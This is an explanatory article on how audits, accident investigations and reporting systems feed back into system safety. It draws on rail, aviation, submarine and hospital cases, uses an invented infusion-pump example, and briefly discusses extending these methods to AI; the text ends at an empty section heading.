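# Audits, accident investigations and reporting systems as safety feedback: how they work in aviation and healthcare, and for AI

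## How safety feedback works

Safety feedback is information an organisation gathers about how a hazardous system behaves in use, to correct the system's design, its operating rules and the safety analysis behind them. Airlines, hospitals, railways and nuclear plants gather it mainly by auditing their operations, investigating accidents and incidents, and taking reports from the people who do the work. The practice belongs to system safety, a branch of engineering that American aerospace engineers pioneered in the 1950s. Much of its present vocabulary comes from *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011). Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control, in which losses happen when the people and devices in charge of a system fail to keep its behaviour within safe limits.

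### The basic terms

The doors of an underground train can illustrate these terms. On London's Jubilee line, a circuit called the door interlock is complete only when every passenger door is fully shut. The completed circuit lights a blue indicator in the cab and lets the train start. Because a faulty door would otherwise strand the train, the cab also has a sealed switch that bypasses the interlock. The example comes from *Train travelling with doors open on the Jubilee line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) on a day when this arrangement failed.

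An **accident** is an unplanned event that causes a loss, such as death, injury or serious damage. One example is a passenger falling from a moving train. A **hazard** is an earlier system state that, in the worst surrounding conditions, will lead to an accident, such as the train moving with a door open. Whether anyone falls out depends on how full the carriage is and where passengers are leaning, which designers don't control. Leveson uses "hazard" for an aircraft flying too close to a mountain, not for the mountain itself as people in aviation often do, because engineers can do something about the aircraft being too close.

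A **safety constraint** is a limit on a system's behaviour that must hold to avoid a hazard. For example, a train must not move while a door is open. Engineers derive these constraints from a **hazard analysis**, a study of how the system could reach the hazardous state (Leveson's method is STPA, System-Theoretic Process Analysis). The **safety control structure** consists of everyone and everything that enforces the constraints, along with the orders passed down and the feedback passed up. For the train doors, it runs from the interlock and the driver, up through the London Underground managers who train the drivers and write standards, to the national safety regulator.

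Each controller in that structure, human or automatic, acts on a **process model**, its representation of the state and behaviour of the thing it controls. On 1 September 2018, some doors failed to open properly on a train at Finchley Road station. The driver meant to turn a switch that would have given him another way to work the doors, but turned the interlock bypass instead. According to TfL (Transport for London, the public body responsible for the Underground), he did not know that doors were still open when he started the train. The interlock would normally have prevented the train from starting, but he had just disabled it. The train ran for 56 seconds, at up to 62 km/h, with ten doorways open and about thirty people on board, none of whom fell.

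Finchley Road was therefore an **incident**, an event that shows a safety problem, whether or not it causes harm. It was also a **near miss**, an incident that could have caused a loss but did not.

### Why analysis before operation is not enough

A hazard analysis made before a system enters service is a set of predictions, and Leveson lists several ways they can go wrong. Designers may misjudge how people will use the system or fail to foresee some hazards, and the controls they counted on may be badly implemented. Her example is the DC-10 airliner. Its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, put the chance of an engine losing power on take-off and damaging the slats (movable surfaces on the front of the wing that add lift) at less than one in a billion flights. It happened four times in the first few years of service. Leveson remarks that even one such event should have raised doubts about the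 model, but the manufacturer changed nothing until the failure had led to an accident.

Even a sound safety analysis goes out of date as work changes, and Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained why work tends to become less safe. Jens Rasmussen, who had studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, described work as movement within a space that has three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the point where work no longer functions safely. People constantly vary how they do a job, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers push for lower costs and workers look for the way that takes the least effort, and both pressures steadily move the work towards the safety boundary.

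Several independent layers of protection can hide a system's movement towards an accident. A person who skips one defence sees no effect because the others still hold, and how close that person is to an accident depends on which defences colleagues elsewhere have skipped. Rasmussen traced this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. Added equipment, excess passengers and overloaded trucks had made the ship less stable, while time pressure and a transfer to a different port had changed how the crew docked. The people behind these decisions worked in different departments and organisations. Each was saving money or time locally, and none was in a position to see their combined effect. Rasmussen argued that in such a state an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour sets off the accident, and that if that act had not occurred, another would probably have set it off later.

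Drift can also consist of reasonable adjustments that nobody announces. In a friendly-fire accident that Leveson analyses, the controllers aboard American surveillance aircraft had gradually stopped handing over helicopters as they entered and left a no-fly zone. They had also stopped using a code for destinations that the helicopter pilots believed was still in use. The operation's safety depended on the controllers knowing where every aircraft was, and over time they no longer did. Nobody noticed until after the shooting. Success makes such changes harder to see. In her lecture slides *Safety in Operations* (MIT OpenCourseWare), Leveson points to the delay between relaxing a control and having an accident, during which people lower their estimate of the risk.

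Rasmussen based his account of drift on field studies and on inquiries into disasters such as Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. Because inquiries begin with systems that failed, they cannot show how many organisations live under the same pressures without harm. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift he described, which is evidence that the pressures he named are enough to produce it, but not of how often they do. Still, drift does happen, and the people inside it may have no sign of it, which is enough to support the case for feedback.

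### What operational feedback is for

According to Leveson, feedback from operation serves to find flaws in the original hazard analysis and design, and to detect unsafe changes before they cause a loss. The Finchley Road investigation found both kinds of problem. The design was flawed because London Underground's own standards required an audible alarm whenever a train moved with its doors open, and this type of train had none. The trains had also changed. Drivers originally drove them by hand, but between 2006 and 2008 the company converted them to automatic operation, which left drivers mostly monitoring until a fault occurred. RAIB said a possible underlying factor was that training had not prepared drivers for the sudden increase in workload when that happened.

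According to Leveson, finding a flaw should also lead to an examination of the process that let it through. If a pressure relief valve on a tank turns out to be badly designed, a company can replace that valve and the same valve everywhere else in the plant. It can also find out what went wrong in the analysis and testing used to approve the valve, since the same problem may have let through other faults.

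This kind of feedback differs from the instrument readings that an operator uses from moment to moment. The blue light in the cab is real-time feedback, which shows the driver within a second or so whether the doors are shut, so that he can decide whether to start. Operational feedback is slower and goes to other people. RAIB published its findings ten months after the incident, for the managers and engineers who decide what instruments the cab should have, what the rules require and how drivers train. Operational feedback exists partly to fix problems with real-time feedback. As Rasmussen put it, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." At Finchley Road the driver lacked a signal that he needed, and London Underground could not have learned from the existing signals, however closely it watched them, that its standard called for another.

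### The three channels

Leveson set out three channels for operational feedback, and they differ in what sets them off.

An **audit** is a planned check of whether safety constraints are enforced and design assumptions still hold. Because no event has to trigger it, an audit can find a weakness while the system still appears to work. An auditor who compared the Jubilee line trains with the company's door standard could have found the missing alarm in any year before 2018. Audits are weakest at finding problems nobody has anticipated, because auditors work from known constraints and assumptions. Leveson adds that people may tidy up for the visit and go back to normal afterwards.

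An **investigation** examines something that has happened, so it can uncover combinations of factors that no checklist contains. At Finchley Road, these were a probable overload of the door control system, a driver short of sleep or food, and a panel on which he could turn the wrong switch. (Leveson's method for investigations is CAST, Causal Analysis based on System Theory.) But an investigation covers only one event, and it comes after the hazard has occurred. People are also tempted to stop at a single cause close to the event, usually a component or the person at the controls.

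A **reporting system** is a permanent channel through which people or organisations tell a safety body about incidents and hazards. It picks up everyday workarounds and small failures that auditors rarely see and that are too minor to investigate. It can also reveal patterns across sites. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant began when a relief valve stuck open. Eleven such valves had stuck open at other American plants in the previous nine years, a pattern that no single plant's staff could see from their own records. Operators already had to report irregular events to the regulator, but it did not analyse the reports consistently until after the accident. Reporting also depends on someone noticing the problem, and the Finchley Road driver could not have reported open doors that he believed were closed. People must also be willing to report, so "just culture" policies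 protect those who admit honest mistakes.

Audits, investigations and reporting systems can inform one another. Repeated reports of a fault can justify an investigation, and its findings give the next auditor something specific to check.

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology extended the use of audits, accident investigations and reporting systems to AI. He argued that choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, because the harm arises from how people and institutions use it. He distinguished the feedback a controller receives in real time from these three slower channels, whose results he said should inform the design, the safety constraints, the process model and the division of responsibilities.

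In Dobbe's version, control requires four things: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the ability to act on the system, the ability to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. He applied these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities using a risk-classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. In his analysis, the system used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and contained no model of what a false accusation does to a household. In the chapter, he argues for the transfer but does not test it. He judged in 2022 that AI auditing was in its infancy and cautioned that the flexibility of AI systems makes it hard to write down good process models and control structures for them.

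### One finding, from observation to check

A finding changes safety only if it completes a feedback loop, in which people observe and analyse a problem, engineers revise the hazard analysis, the organisation changes a constraint or a design, and someone checks that the change works. The finding about the missing alarm on the Jubilee line went through most of these steps.

The observation came from outside the company's formal channels. A passenger filmed 14 seconds of the journey and posted the video on Twitter, according to Railnews' *TfL launches inquiry after ‘open doors’ incident* (2018). The train's data recorder showed that the driver had turned the bypass switch about 83 seconds after stopping at the platform.

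RAIB judged that sudden workload, fatigue or low blood sugar had probably influenced the driver, and then asked why there had been so little to stop his mistake. Other Underground trains sounded a warning if they moved with the interlock bypassed. RAIB recommended that London Underground review its door safety systems, including the bypass switch, and fix whatever fell short of current good practice.

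*RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2023) is a letter from the Office of Rail and Road, the railway safety regulator, that sets out London Underground's response. For the **revised hazard analysis**, the company reviewed the door systems and carried out a quantified risk assessment. It concluded that it could not design out the bypass, because staff need it to move a broken-down train, and that waiting about three years for the next package of train modifications kept the risk in the "broadly acceptable" region, which the company's standards set at one in a million.

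The **change** was modest. By spring 2022 the company had fitted a stronger seal and larger warning labels to the switch, although the regulator had pressed it in 2020 to find something more effective. By June 2023 the company had narrowed the technical options to four, all of them audible alarms, and had funding to study them but no delivery date. The safety constraint did not need rewriting, because the standard already required an alarm, but it had not been enforced on these trains. The company acknowledged that an alarm would only remind drivers and would not physically stop them from leaving with the doors open.

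The **check** is the weakest part. When the regulator asked how the company was monitoring the seal and labels, the company replied that counting how often drivers used the bypass would require downloading data from every train by hand, and that it had decided against doing so for such a rare event. It added that nothing similar had happened since 2018, and that there had been very few cases, if any, in the ten years before. That record is weak evidence that the new seal works. If such events occur at random about once in ten years, the chance of seeing none in just under five years is around 60 per cent even when nothing has improved. A count of bypass uses would have been far more informative, because drivers presumably use the bypass more often than they leave a station with the doors open.

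The regulator closed the recommendation in August 2023 but said it would keep monitoring the technical work. RAIB's *Recommendation Status Report* (2024) listed the recommendation as closed and recorded no concern.

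## Deciding what to check and what to report

NASA's Space Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month shortly before it lost the orbiter Columbia. According to Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, none of them helped to predict the loss or showed that the programme was drifting towards higher risk. London Underground, by contrast, never collected the one count that would have tested its new seal on the Jubilee line. In Leveson's approach, an organisation starts from its hazard analysis, identifies the assumptions behind each safety constraint, and collects the information that would show those assumptions failing.

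### Why familiar counts can mislead

Companies often judge their safety by how many workers get hurt. Injuries are easy to count and common enough to show a trend, but many come from falls, lifting and hand tools, which have little to do with whether a chemical tank is about to overflow. Cutting maintenance can even reduce injuries for a while, because fewer people do risky repair work. Leveson cites the official report on major incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland, which suggested that focusing on personal injury rates may give industries a false sense of safety. Her lecture slides for MIT OpenCourseWare list "Our accident rates are going down" as one sign of a "culture of denial".

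Component failure rates have a different weakness, because accidents can happen when nothing has broken. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Its software allowed the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, to deploy only when switches sensed weight on the wheels. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches did not activate, so the reversers stayed shut. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment. Statistics on broken parts would not have revealed this danger, because it came from the combination of the landing, the software and the pilots' expectations.

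### From losses to constraints

Analysts using STPA look for such combinations in four steps. An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a programmed rate, can illustrate them. The hospital, pump and figures are invented.

Pharmacists load the pump with a drug library, a list of drugs with an upper dose limit for each. A nurse selects the drug and enters the dose. If the dose is above the limit, the pump warns the nurse, who can correct the dose or override the warning. The pump also has a basic mode, which skips the library, for drugs not on the list.

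**Losses and hazards.** The loss is a patient's death or injury. One hazard is that a patient is receiving a drug faster than is safe, and another is that a patient is not receiving a drug they need. Leveson and Thomas advise against listing component faults such as "the pump motor fails" at this stage, because that makes other causes easy to overlook. Negating a hazard gives a constraint, for example that a patient must not receive a drug faster than is safe. A second constraint is that if this does happen, staff must detect it and stop it before it does harm.

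The analyst draws a **control structure**, a diagram of who controls what, without assuming that anyone obeys. Here the prescriber orders a dose, the nurse programs the pump and pharmacists set the limits, and readings from the pump and the patient go back to them.

This step also produces the first feedback requirements. For each of a controller's responsibilities, the analyst asks what the controller must know to carry it out and what information would provide that knowledge. In the handbook's example, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it must detect when the aircraft is skidding, which requires the wheel speeds. In the hospital, pharmacists have to keep the dose limits suitable, so they must know where a limit no longer fits. For that they need a record of overridden warnings by ward and drug, whether or not the pump currently stores one.

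**Unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways. For the nurse's command to run an infusion, they might be:

- *Not giving the command:* the nurse does not start a drug that the patient urgently needs.
- *Giving it:* the nurse starts an infusion at ten times the ordered dose.
- *Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order:* the nurse starts a new infusion before stopping an old one of the same drug.
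- *Stopping too soon or continuing too long:* the nurse leaves the infusion running after the order has ended.

Each entry has to state the circumstances in which the command is unsafe, since the pump is meant to start infusions. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, meaning that every unsafe command falls into at least one of them, but analysts still have to think of the circumstances themselves.

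**Causal scenarios.** The analyst then asks why a nurse would start a tenfold dose. The prescriber's order may contain the error, or hospital procedure may let a nurse override a warning without a second opinion. The nurse's process model may be wrong, perhaps from confusing milligrams with micrograms. In basic mode, the nurse would get no warning. The analyst also considers correct commands that the equipment does not carry out, such as a pump that keeps running after the nurse cancels.

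These scenarios lead to more detailed constraints. For example, a nurse must not start a dose above the limit unless the prescriber has confirmed it, the pump must check every dose against the library, and the pump must stop when the nurse cancels.

The handbook reports that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. This claim comes from the method's own developers, who refer readers to workshop presentations for some of the details, and finding more scenarios does not necessarily mean fewer accidents. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems, including a text-to-image model, and found that its main steps still applied with a few adaptations.

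### From constraints to indicators

Constraints depend on assumptions about equipment, people and surroundings. Leveson defines a **leading indicator** as a warning sign that one of these assumptions has broken or become dangerously weak. She had recorded such assumptions while helping to certify TCAS, a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. One was that commercial aircraft fly no faster than 600 knots, so two of them can approach each other at no more than 1,200 knots. Another was that, over the following twenty years, traffic would not exceed 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. Many of the device's calculations use that density, so somebody has to monitor it and redo the calculations if it rises.

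Leveson argues that checking safety assumptions could have revealed that the control structure was degrading before the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. The onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, and the air traffic controller had given conflicting instructions. The system's safety depended on two controllers being on duty, pilots following TCAS in a conflict, and airlines training them to do so. For some time, the Swiss control centre had not kept two controllers on duty at night. One airline had long failed to train its pilots to follow TCAS in a conflict, and apparently either nobody was responsible for checking this or whoever was responsible wasn't doing it. Nobody had collected information on whether pilots had disobeyed TCAS before.

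Her method requires a written record for each indicator that states the assumption behind it, how and when to check it, and what to do if the assumption no longer holds. She wants the response decided in advance because people tend to explain away unwelcome findings. At the Bhopal chemical plant, when staff switched off the refrigeration unit that cooled a toxic chemical, they also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm, which removed the early warning.

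Leveson chooses which assumptions to watch by asking whether each could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely that is. She distrusts such estimates for new technology. Battery malfunctions on the Boeing 787 were expected once in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. Her test selects more assumptions than likelihood estimates would, so an organisation still has to rank them by how severe the resulting loss could be.

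For the invented pump, the record might look like this:

| Constraint | Assumption | Channel and timing | Threshold | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses must not start a dose above the limit unless the prescriber has confirmed it | Nurses override under 5% of warnings | Audit of pump logs, every three months | 5% or more | Review overrides by ward and drug; correct the limits or the warning |
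| Same | Nurses can reach a prescriber within ten minutes | Staff reports, read weekly | Two reports of longer waits in a month | Change the on-call rota |
| The pump must check every dose against the library | Nurses use the library for at least 95% of infusions | Audit of pump logs, every three months | Below 95% | Ask nurses why they use basic mode; add missing drugs |
| Same | One limit per drug suits every ward | Audit, whenever a ward adopts a new drug or treatment protocol | Any limit that does not fit | Correct the limit before treatment starts |
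| The pump must stop when the nurse cancels | The cancel command always works | Investigation, after any report that it did not | One event | Withdraw the pump, keep its log, reopen the hazard analysis |

Nurses sometimes have good reason to override a warning, so only the rate of overrides is informative. But a single case of a pump not responding to a cancel command is enough to meet the threshold, because its designers thought they had prevented that failure.

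The check on dose limits uses a signpost, Leveson's term for a foreseeable change that triggers a check, so nobody has to check the limits every week. Design can make other checks unnecessary. If the pump had no basic mode, nobody would need to count how often nurses used it, although the hospital would need another way to give drugs missing from the library.

Savings like these make the method more practical than the number of assumptions suggests. When an early version was applied to NASA's safety organisation, it produced 250 potential risks, but most needed no continual assessment. Leveson also reports a trial at a drinking water plant, where Dokas and colleagues used an extension of STPA to identify 43 warning signs. The operators were already using six of them, and the plant adopted 14 that managers and staff thought important enough. The trial shows that the method can find signals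 that experienced people consider useful, but it does not show that those signals come before accidents. Leveson describes her own experience with TCAS as anecdotal and calls for more careful evaluation.

### An audit finds 18 per cent

Suppose the first audit of the pump logs finds 1,000 warnings, of which nurses overrode 180. The assumption that they would override less than 5 per cent was wrong, because they overrode 18 per cent, so the planned review begins.

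The auditors sort the overrides by ward and drug and find that 130 came from one sedative in intensive care. Doctors there deliberately order higher doses of it than other wards do, but the library has one limit for the whole hospital, so every infusion set off a warning, which the nurse overrode. In 48 of the other 50 overrides, the dose matched the prescriber's order. In the remaining two, both in intensive care, nurses had typed ten times the ordered dose of another drug. They noticed the patients' blood pressure falling and stopped the pumps in time, and later told the auditors that they had mistaken the warning for the usual one.

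The assumption that one limit suits every ward has therefore failed too. The hospital's check missed this because it ran only when a ward changed its drugs or protocols, and intensive care had used the higher doses since before the pumps arrived. A signpost triggered by change cannot reveal an assumption that was wrong from the start, so the hospital also needs to compare every limit with current practice once, when the pumps arrive.

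The hazard analysis also had a gap. It covered a nurse who confuses two units, but not a library whose false alarms lead nurses to ignore real ones. The constraint must now require the pump to check every dose against *a limit suited to the patient's ward*. That alone would not bring the override rate back under 5 per cent, since without the sedative there would still be 50 overrides among 870 warnings, or nearly 6 per cent. The hospital therefore also asks the manufacturer to redesign the pump so that a dose more than five times the limit will not start until a second nurse has entered a code.

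The new safeguard could delay an urgent drug, which was the other hazard in the original analysis. It also assumes that a second nurse is always close by, so the table needs a row for that assumption. Leveson describes how a design decision in TCAS also created a new assumption to check. Its designers let pilots turn off the climb and descend instructions during critical moments of take-off and landing, and somebody then had to check that pilots were not turning them off at other times.

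A lower override rate at the next audit will not be enough to show that the changes worked. Nurses tired of warnings could switch to basic mode, which gives none, and the rate would fall while patients lost their protection. The auditors also have to check the share of infusions that go through the library. Real hospitals have this problem. A 2016 study cited by the Joint Commission, the American hospital accreditor, in its *Sentinel Event Alert 63* found that bypassing the pump or its library accounted for about 10 per cent of infusion errors and policy violations.

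Published data would also have cast doubt on the 5 per cent assumption before the pump entered service. *High-alert medication administration and intravenous smart pumps* (Marwitz, Giuliano and Su, 2019) found that clinicians in several hospitals overrode most alerts, whatever the type of pump. Some evidence also supports correcting the library. *Optimizing the use of dose error reduction software on intravenous infusion pumps* (Hughes, Cole and Tims, 2024) describes a children's hospital that was trying to raise use of the dose-checking software from 46 to 75 per cent of infusions. It found that updating the library did more than any other step to raise use and reduce alerts. *Intravenous smart pump drug library compliance*, a study of 44 hospitals, found that nurses followed the library more often where it had more profiles, which are separate sets of limits for different kinds of care.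 That is a correlation, and hospitals with many profiles may also train their nurses better.

### Assumptions nobody listed

A list of assumptions leaves out whatever its writers did not think of. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars on the local ferries moved with their engines off, so the rental cars would not start when the boats docked, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. A ferry operator is unlikely to list "cars will still start after the crossing" as an assumption to audit every three months.

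Open-ended reports and investigations are meant to find problems like this one. A deckhand can report that a car will not start without knowing why, if the report form allows free text, and an investigator can trace the fault to a company that the ferry operator never thought of as part of its system. This approach works well when the first sign of trouble is a stranded car or a near miss, but much less well when it is the catastrophe itself. Leveson maintains that major accidents always have warning signs, but concedes that people may be able to recognise them only in hindsight.

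Designers can sometimes protect against a hazard without knowing its causes. A cap on the pump's flow rate would limit an overdose whether it began with a typing error, a software fault or something nobody had imagined, although the cap would have to be high enough for the patients who need the highest rate. When an accident happens without warning from any indicator, Leveson wants the organisation to find out whether it failed to check a suitable indicator or never identified one. In the second case, the organisation needs to correct its analysis as well as its list of indicators.

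## Running an audit

An audit's value depends on whether the auditors see the work as people normally do it. Managers may hand over a complete file that doesn't match the actual work, staff may take more care while someone is watching, and auditors may have reasons not to look closely.

### The procedure

1. **Set the scope.** Auditors take the safety constraints and the assumptions behind them, and turn each into a question that evidence could answer with a "no". In the invented hospital, "Is there a policy on overriding pump warnings?" is a poor question, because a document settles it. "Can a nurse reach a prescriber within ten minutes at three in the morning?" is a better one. Leveson also wants auditors to check process models, which here means finding out whether pharmacists and managers are right about how nurses use the pumps.

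2. **Choose the auditors.** They need to know the work well enough to recognise a workaround, and the people they audit should have no power over their pay or careers. It is hard to find people who meet both conditions.

3. **Gather evidence.** Auditors use records, observation and interviews because each leaves something out. A pump's log shows that a nurse overrode a warning, but not why. Watching a shift might show that she silences the alarm before reading it, and an interview might show what she thinks it means. Leveson wants auditors to test what staff actually know, because managers may believe in training that exists only in the manuals.

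4. **Discuss findings on the spot.** Organisations often discourage discussion during the visit and wait for a written report. Leveson prefers to talk through each problem and its possible solutions while the people who understand it are together. Staff can also correct an auditor who has misread something. A friendly discussion can talk a real problem away, though, so it makes sense for auditors to write down what they saw beforehand.

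5. **Write the report.** Each finding should name the constraint or assumption, give the evidence, and estimate how far the problem extends beyond the sample. During the last shipyard maintenance of the American submarine USS *Thresher*, inspectors tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints and found 14 per cent substandard. About twenty bad joints might look like a repair list, but if the sample was typical, the vessel had more than 400. The Navy let it go to sea, and it sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board.

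6. **Pass the findings to the hazard analysis.** If staff are ignoring a sound constraint, the organisation has to enforce it better. If an assumption is false, or the auditors have found a danger that nobody analysed, the analysis itself has to change. Each correction needs an owner and a deadline, but a quick local repair doesn't remove the need to update the analysis.

### Auditing management

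Auditors who look only at the front line will mostly find front-line faults. In the invented hospital, they might have recommended more training for the nurses who ignored warnings, although no nurse had the authority to change the dose limit that caused the false alarms.

Leveson therefore wants auditors to examine every level of the safety control structure, including senior managers. That requires the managers' consent, explicit rules, and an independent group senior enough to run the audits. She adds that leaders who accept an audit of their own work and make changes in response show their staff that they take safety seriously.

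### Outsiders who sign without looking

Leveson warns that an outside firm hired for an independent audit may feel subtle pressure to be positive, or less than thorough, to keep the customer. Outsiders may also miss things that anyone who did the work would notice.

The loss of a British military aircraft shows that calling a safety check "independent" can guarantee little. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel ignited on a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), from an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concentrated on the aircraft's safety case, a document meant to identify potentially catastrophic hazards and explain how the organisation controls them.

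BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of that work, and the Ministry of Defence's project team did the third. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and had deliberately not told its customer how many. These included the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team had failed to properly appoint a safety adviser to audit the safety case, and later rated the fire risk "tolerable". Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the task became a "tickbox" exercise.

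Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, added that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod fleet's home base, had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. He also complained that auditors of military safety cases tended to look at the process and not the substance. A former railway inspector had similarly told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that audits in his industry tended to "chase paper trails". An auditor checking that the Nimrod's safety case had the right format and signatures could have passed it without learning that a compartment with fuel near a pipe at 400 degrees had no fire suppression system. The auditor would have found this out by taking that single hazard, going to the aircraft and asking what would put out a fire there.

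Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces write such documents themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to the military aviation regulator (UK MAA, 2014). But the ministry's own team had failed along with the two companies, so bringing the work in-house is not enough on its own.

### Leveson's participatory audit

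Leveson proposes a "participatory audit", in which the people who run a process help write the rules for auditing it and some of them join the audit team. Experts from other parts of the organisation provide an outside view, and unions may take part. Managers must not use the results to punish or rate anyone. She believes most people don't want to harm others and will be open about problems if they regard the audit as their own.

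Auditors so close to the work may, however, be lenient. They may share the habits of the people they audit, and so see nothing odd in a shortcut. They may also hesitate to criticise a colleague who will audit their own unit next year. Leveson concedes that her rules are so far from common practice that they may seem unrealistic, but replies that the US Navy already audits its submarines this way.

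### SUBSAFE

The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, 54 days after losing the *Thresher*. The programme covers only a submarine's ability to stay watertight and to recover from flooding. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and reactor safety, which keeps the extra work manageable.

Three groups share authority over each submarine. Programme managers are responsible for its cost, schedule and quality, but can choose only among designs that an independent technical authority has approved. A separate safety and quality group enforces the requirements and can challenge the other two.

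A typical audit team has 20 to 30 members. About 80 per cent come from SUBSAFE facilities around the country and the rest from headquarters. Throughout the visit, they talk to staff at the audited facility about problems, and they take what they learn back to their own workplaces.

Two rules make it harder for friendly colleagues to be lenient. Certification requires "objective quality evidence", meaning a statement of fact based on observations, measurements or tests that others can verify. Even a well-made weld can't be certified without it. An auditor must also tie each finding to a clear violation of a requirement or label it an "operational improvement". This protects the facility from an auditor's personal preferences, but it means a mistaken requirement gets less scrutiny than a breach of a good one.

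Until 1986, the Navy audited only individual ships. Its staff then decided that they had become complacent and that the audits were not rigorous enough. Since then, auditors have also examined the facilities and headquarters every two years, which lets people in the shipyards evaluate the officials who set their requirements.

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 15 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. When Leveson published her account in 2011, it had lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarines. At the earlier rate it would have lost about 15 more, so luck is not a plausible explanation. It is much harder to say how much the audits contributed, because the programme also changed designs, materials, welding and training, and submarines changed greatly over the century. Much of Leveson's information also came from people in the programme.

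The Navy postponed the USS *Scorpion*'s SUBSAFE inspections to get it back to sea sooner, and the submarine was lost in 1968. Its loss is limited evidence that SUBSAFE works, because according to Leveson the most likely cause was one of its own torpedoes exploding inside the hull, and the programme doesn't cover weapons safety.

### Watching ordinary flights

SUBSAFE auditors compare work with requirements. Airlines also need to know how crews cope when the requirements don't quite fit the situation. Pilots will not demonstrate this on a test flight with their licence at stake, but the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) is designed to show it. The University of Texas developed LOSA with funding from America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to a paper by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation.

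A trained observer sits in the jumpseat, a spare seat in the cockpit, on an ordinary flight. The observer uses a standard form to record threats, such as a storm or a confusing instruction from the ground, the crew's errors, and how the crew dealt with both. If many crews make the same error on the approach to one airport, the airline has reason to suspect the procedure or the chart before blaming the pilots.

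*Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA)*, by the method's developers, Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), defines LOSA by ten operating characteristics. Most of them, as listed by the aviation news outlet AIN (2018), make crews willing to be watched or make the data reliable. Management and the pilots' association sponsor the audit jointly, crews take part voluntarily, and nobody uses the observations for discipline. A trusted party keeps the data, and analysts verify it before the airline sets targets for improvement and reports back to its pilots. According to the FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), an airline needs no approval for such an audit and has no duty to share the results with the regulator. The LOSA Collaborative, which conducts these audits, also has management and front-line workers sign an agreement that the observations will stay confidential and anonymous (*What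 makes LOSA different from other observational methods?*).

Anonymity has drawbacks. In the US Air Force's version, observers neither debrief the crew nor interview them afterwards, so they lose the on-the-spot discussion that Leveson values. An airline also cannot retrain a crew if it doesn't know which crew made the error. Crews may refuse an observer, and those with the worst habits may be the most likely to refuse, so an airline should publish the refusal rate with the results.

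The method needs some adaptation outside airline cockpits. AIN notes that many business aircraft have no jumpseat for an observer. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Assessments (LOSA)* extends the method to maintenance and to work around parked aircraft, where colleagues observe one another.

### Announced or unannounced visits

If people tidy up before an audit, arriving without warning looks like the solution. The Joint Commission does this, visiting American hospitals every 18 to 36 months to decide whether they keep their accreditation. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, tested whether patients fared differently while the inspectors were there. They compared about 245,000 Medicare admissions during inspection weeks with 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012.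 (Medicare is the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older Americans.)

Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one death in every 800 admissions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22. In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 points. The researchers also shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, and the real gap was larger than 99.5 per cent of the gaps this produced.

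Patients did not time their admissions around inspections, so the comparison is fairly close to an experiment. What staff did differently is unknown. The researchers found no significant change in the other outcomes they measured, including one type of hospital infection and deaths after cardiac arrest. Harvard Chan School's *Patients’ chance of dying decreases during hospital inspections* reports that Barnett compared the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police car.

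If he is right, a surprise visit stops people from preparing, but they still change their behaviour once the auditors arrive, so inspectors see better care than patients usually get. Records made before the visit don't have this problem. The hospital with the infusion pumps could announce its audit, so that nurses and pharmacists have time to talk, and still collect the pump logs from the previous three months. A LOSA observer cannot arrive unannounced, because the crew has to agree to be observed.

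### Whether feedback changes practice

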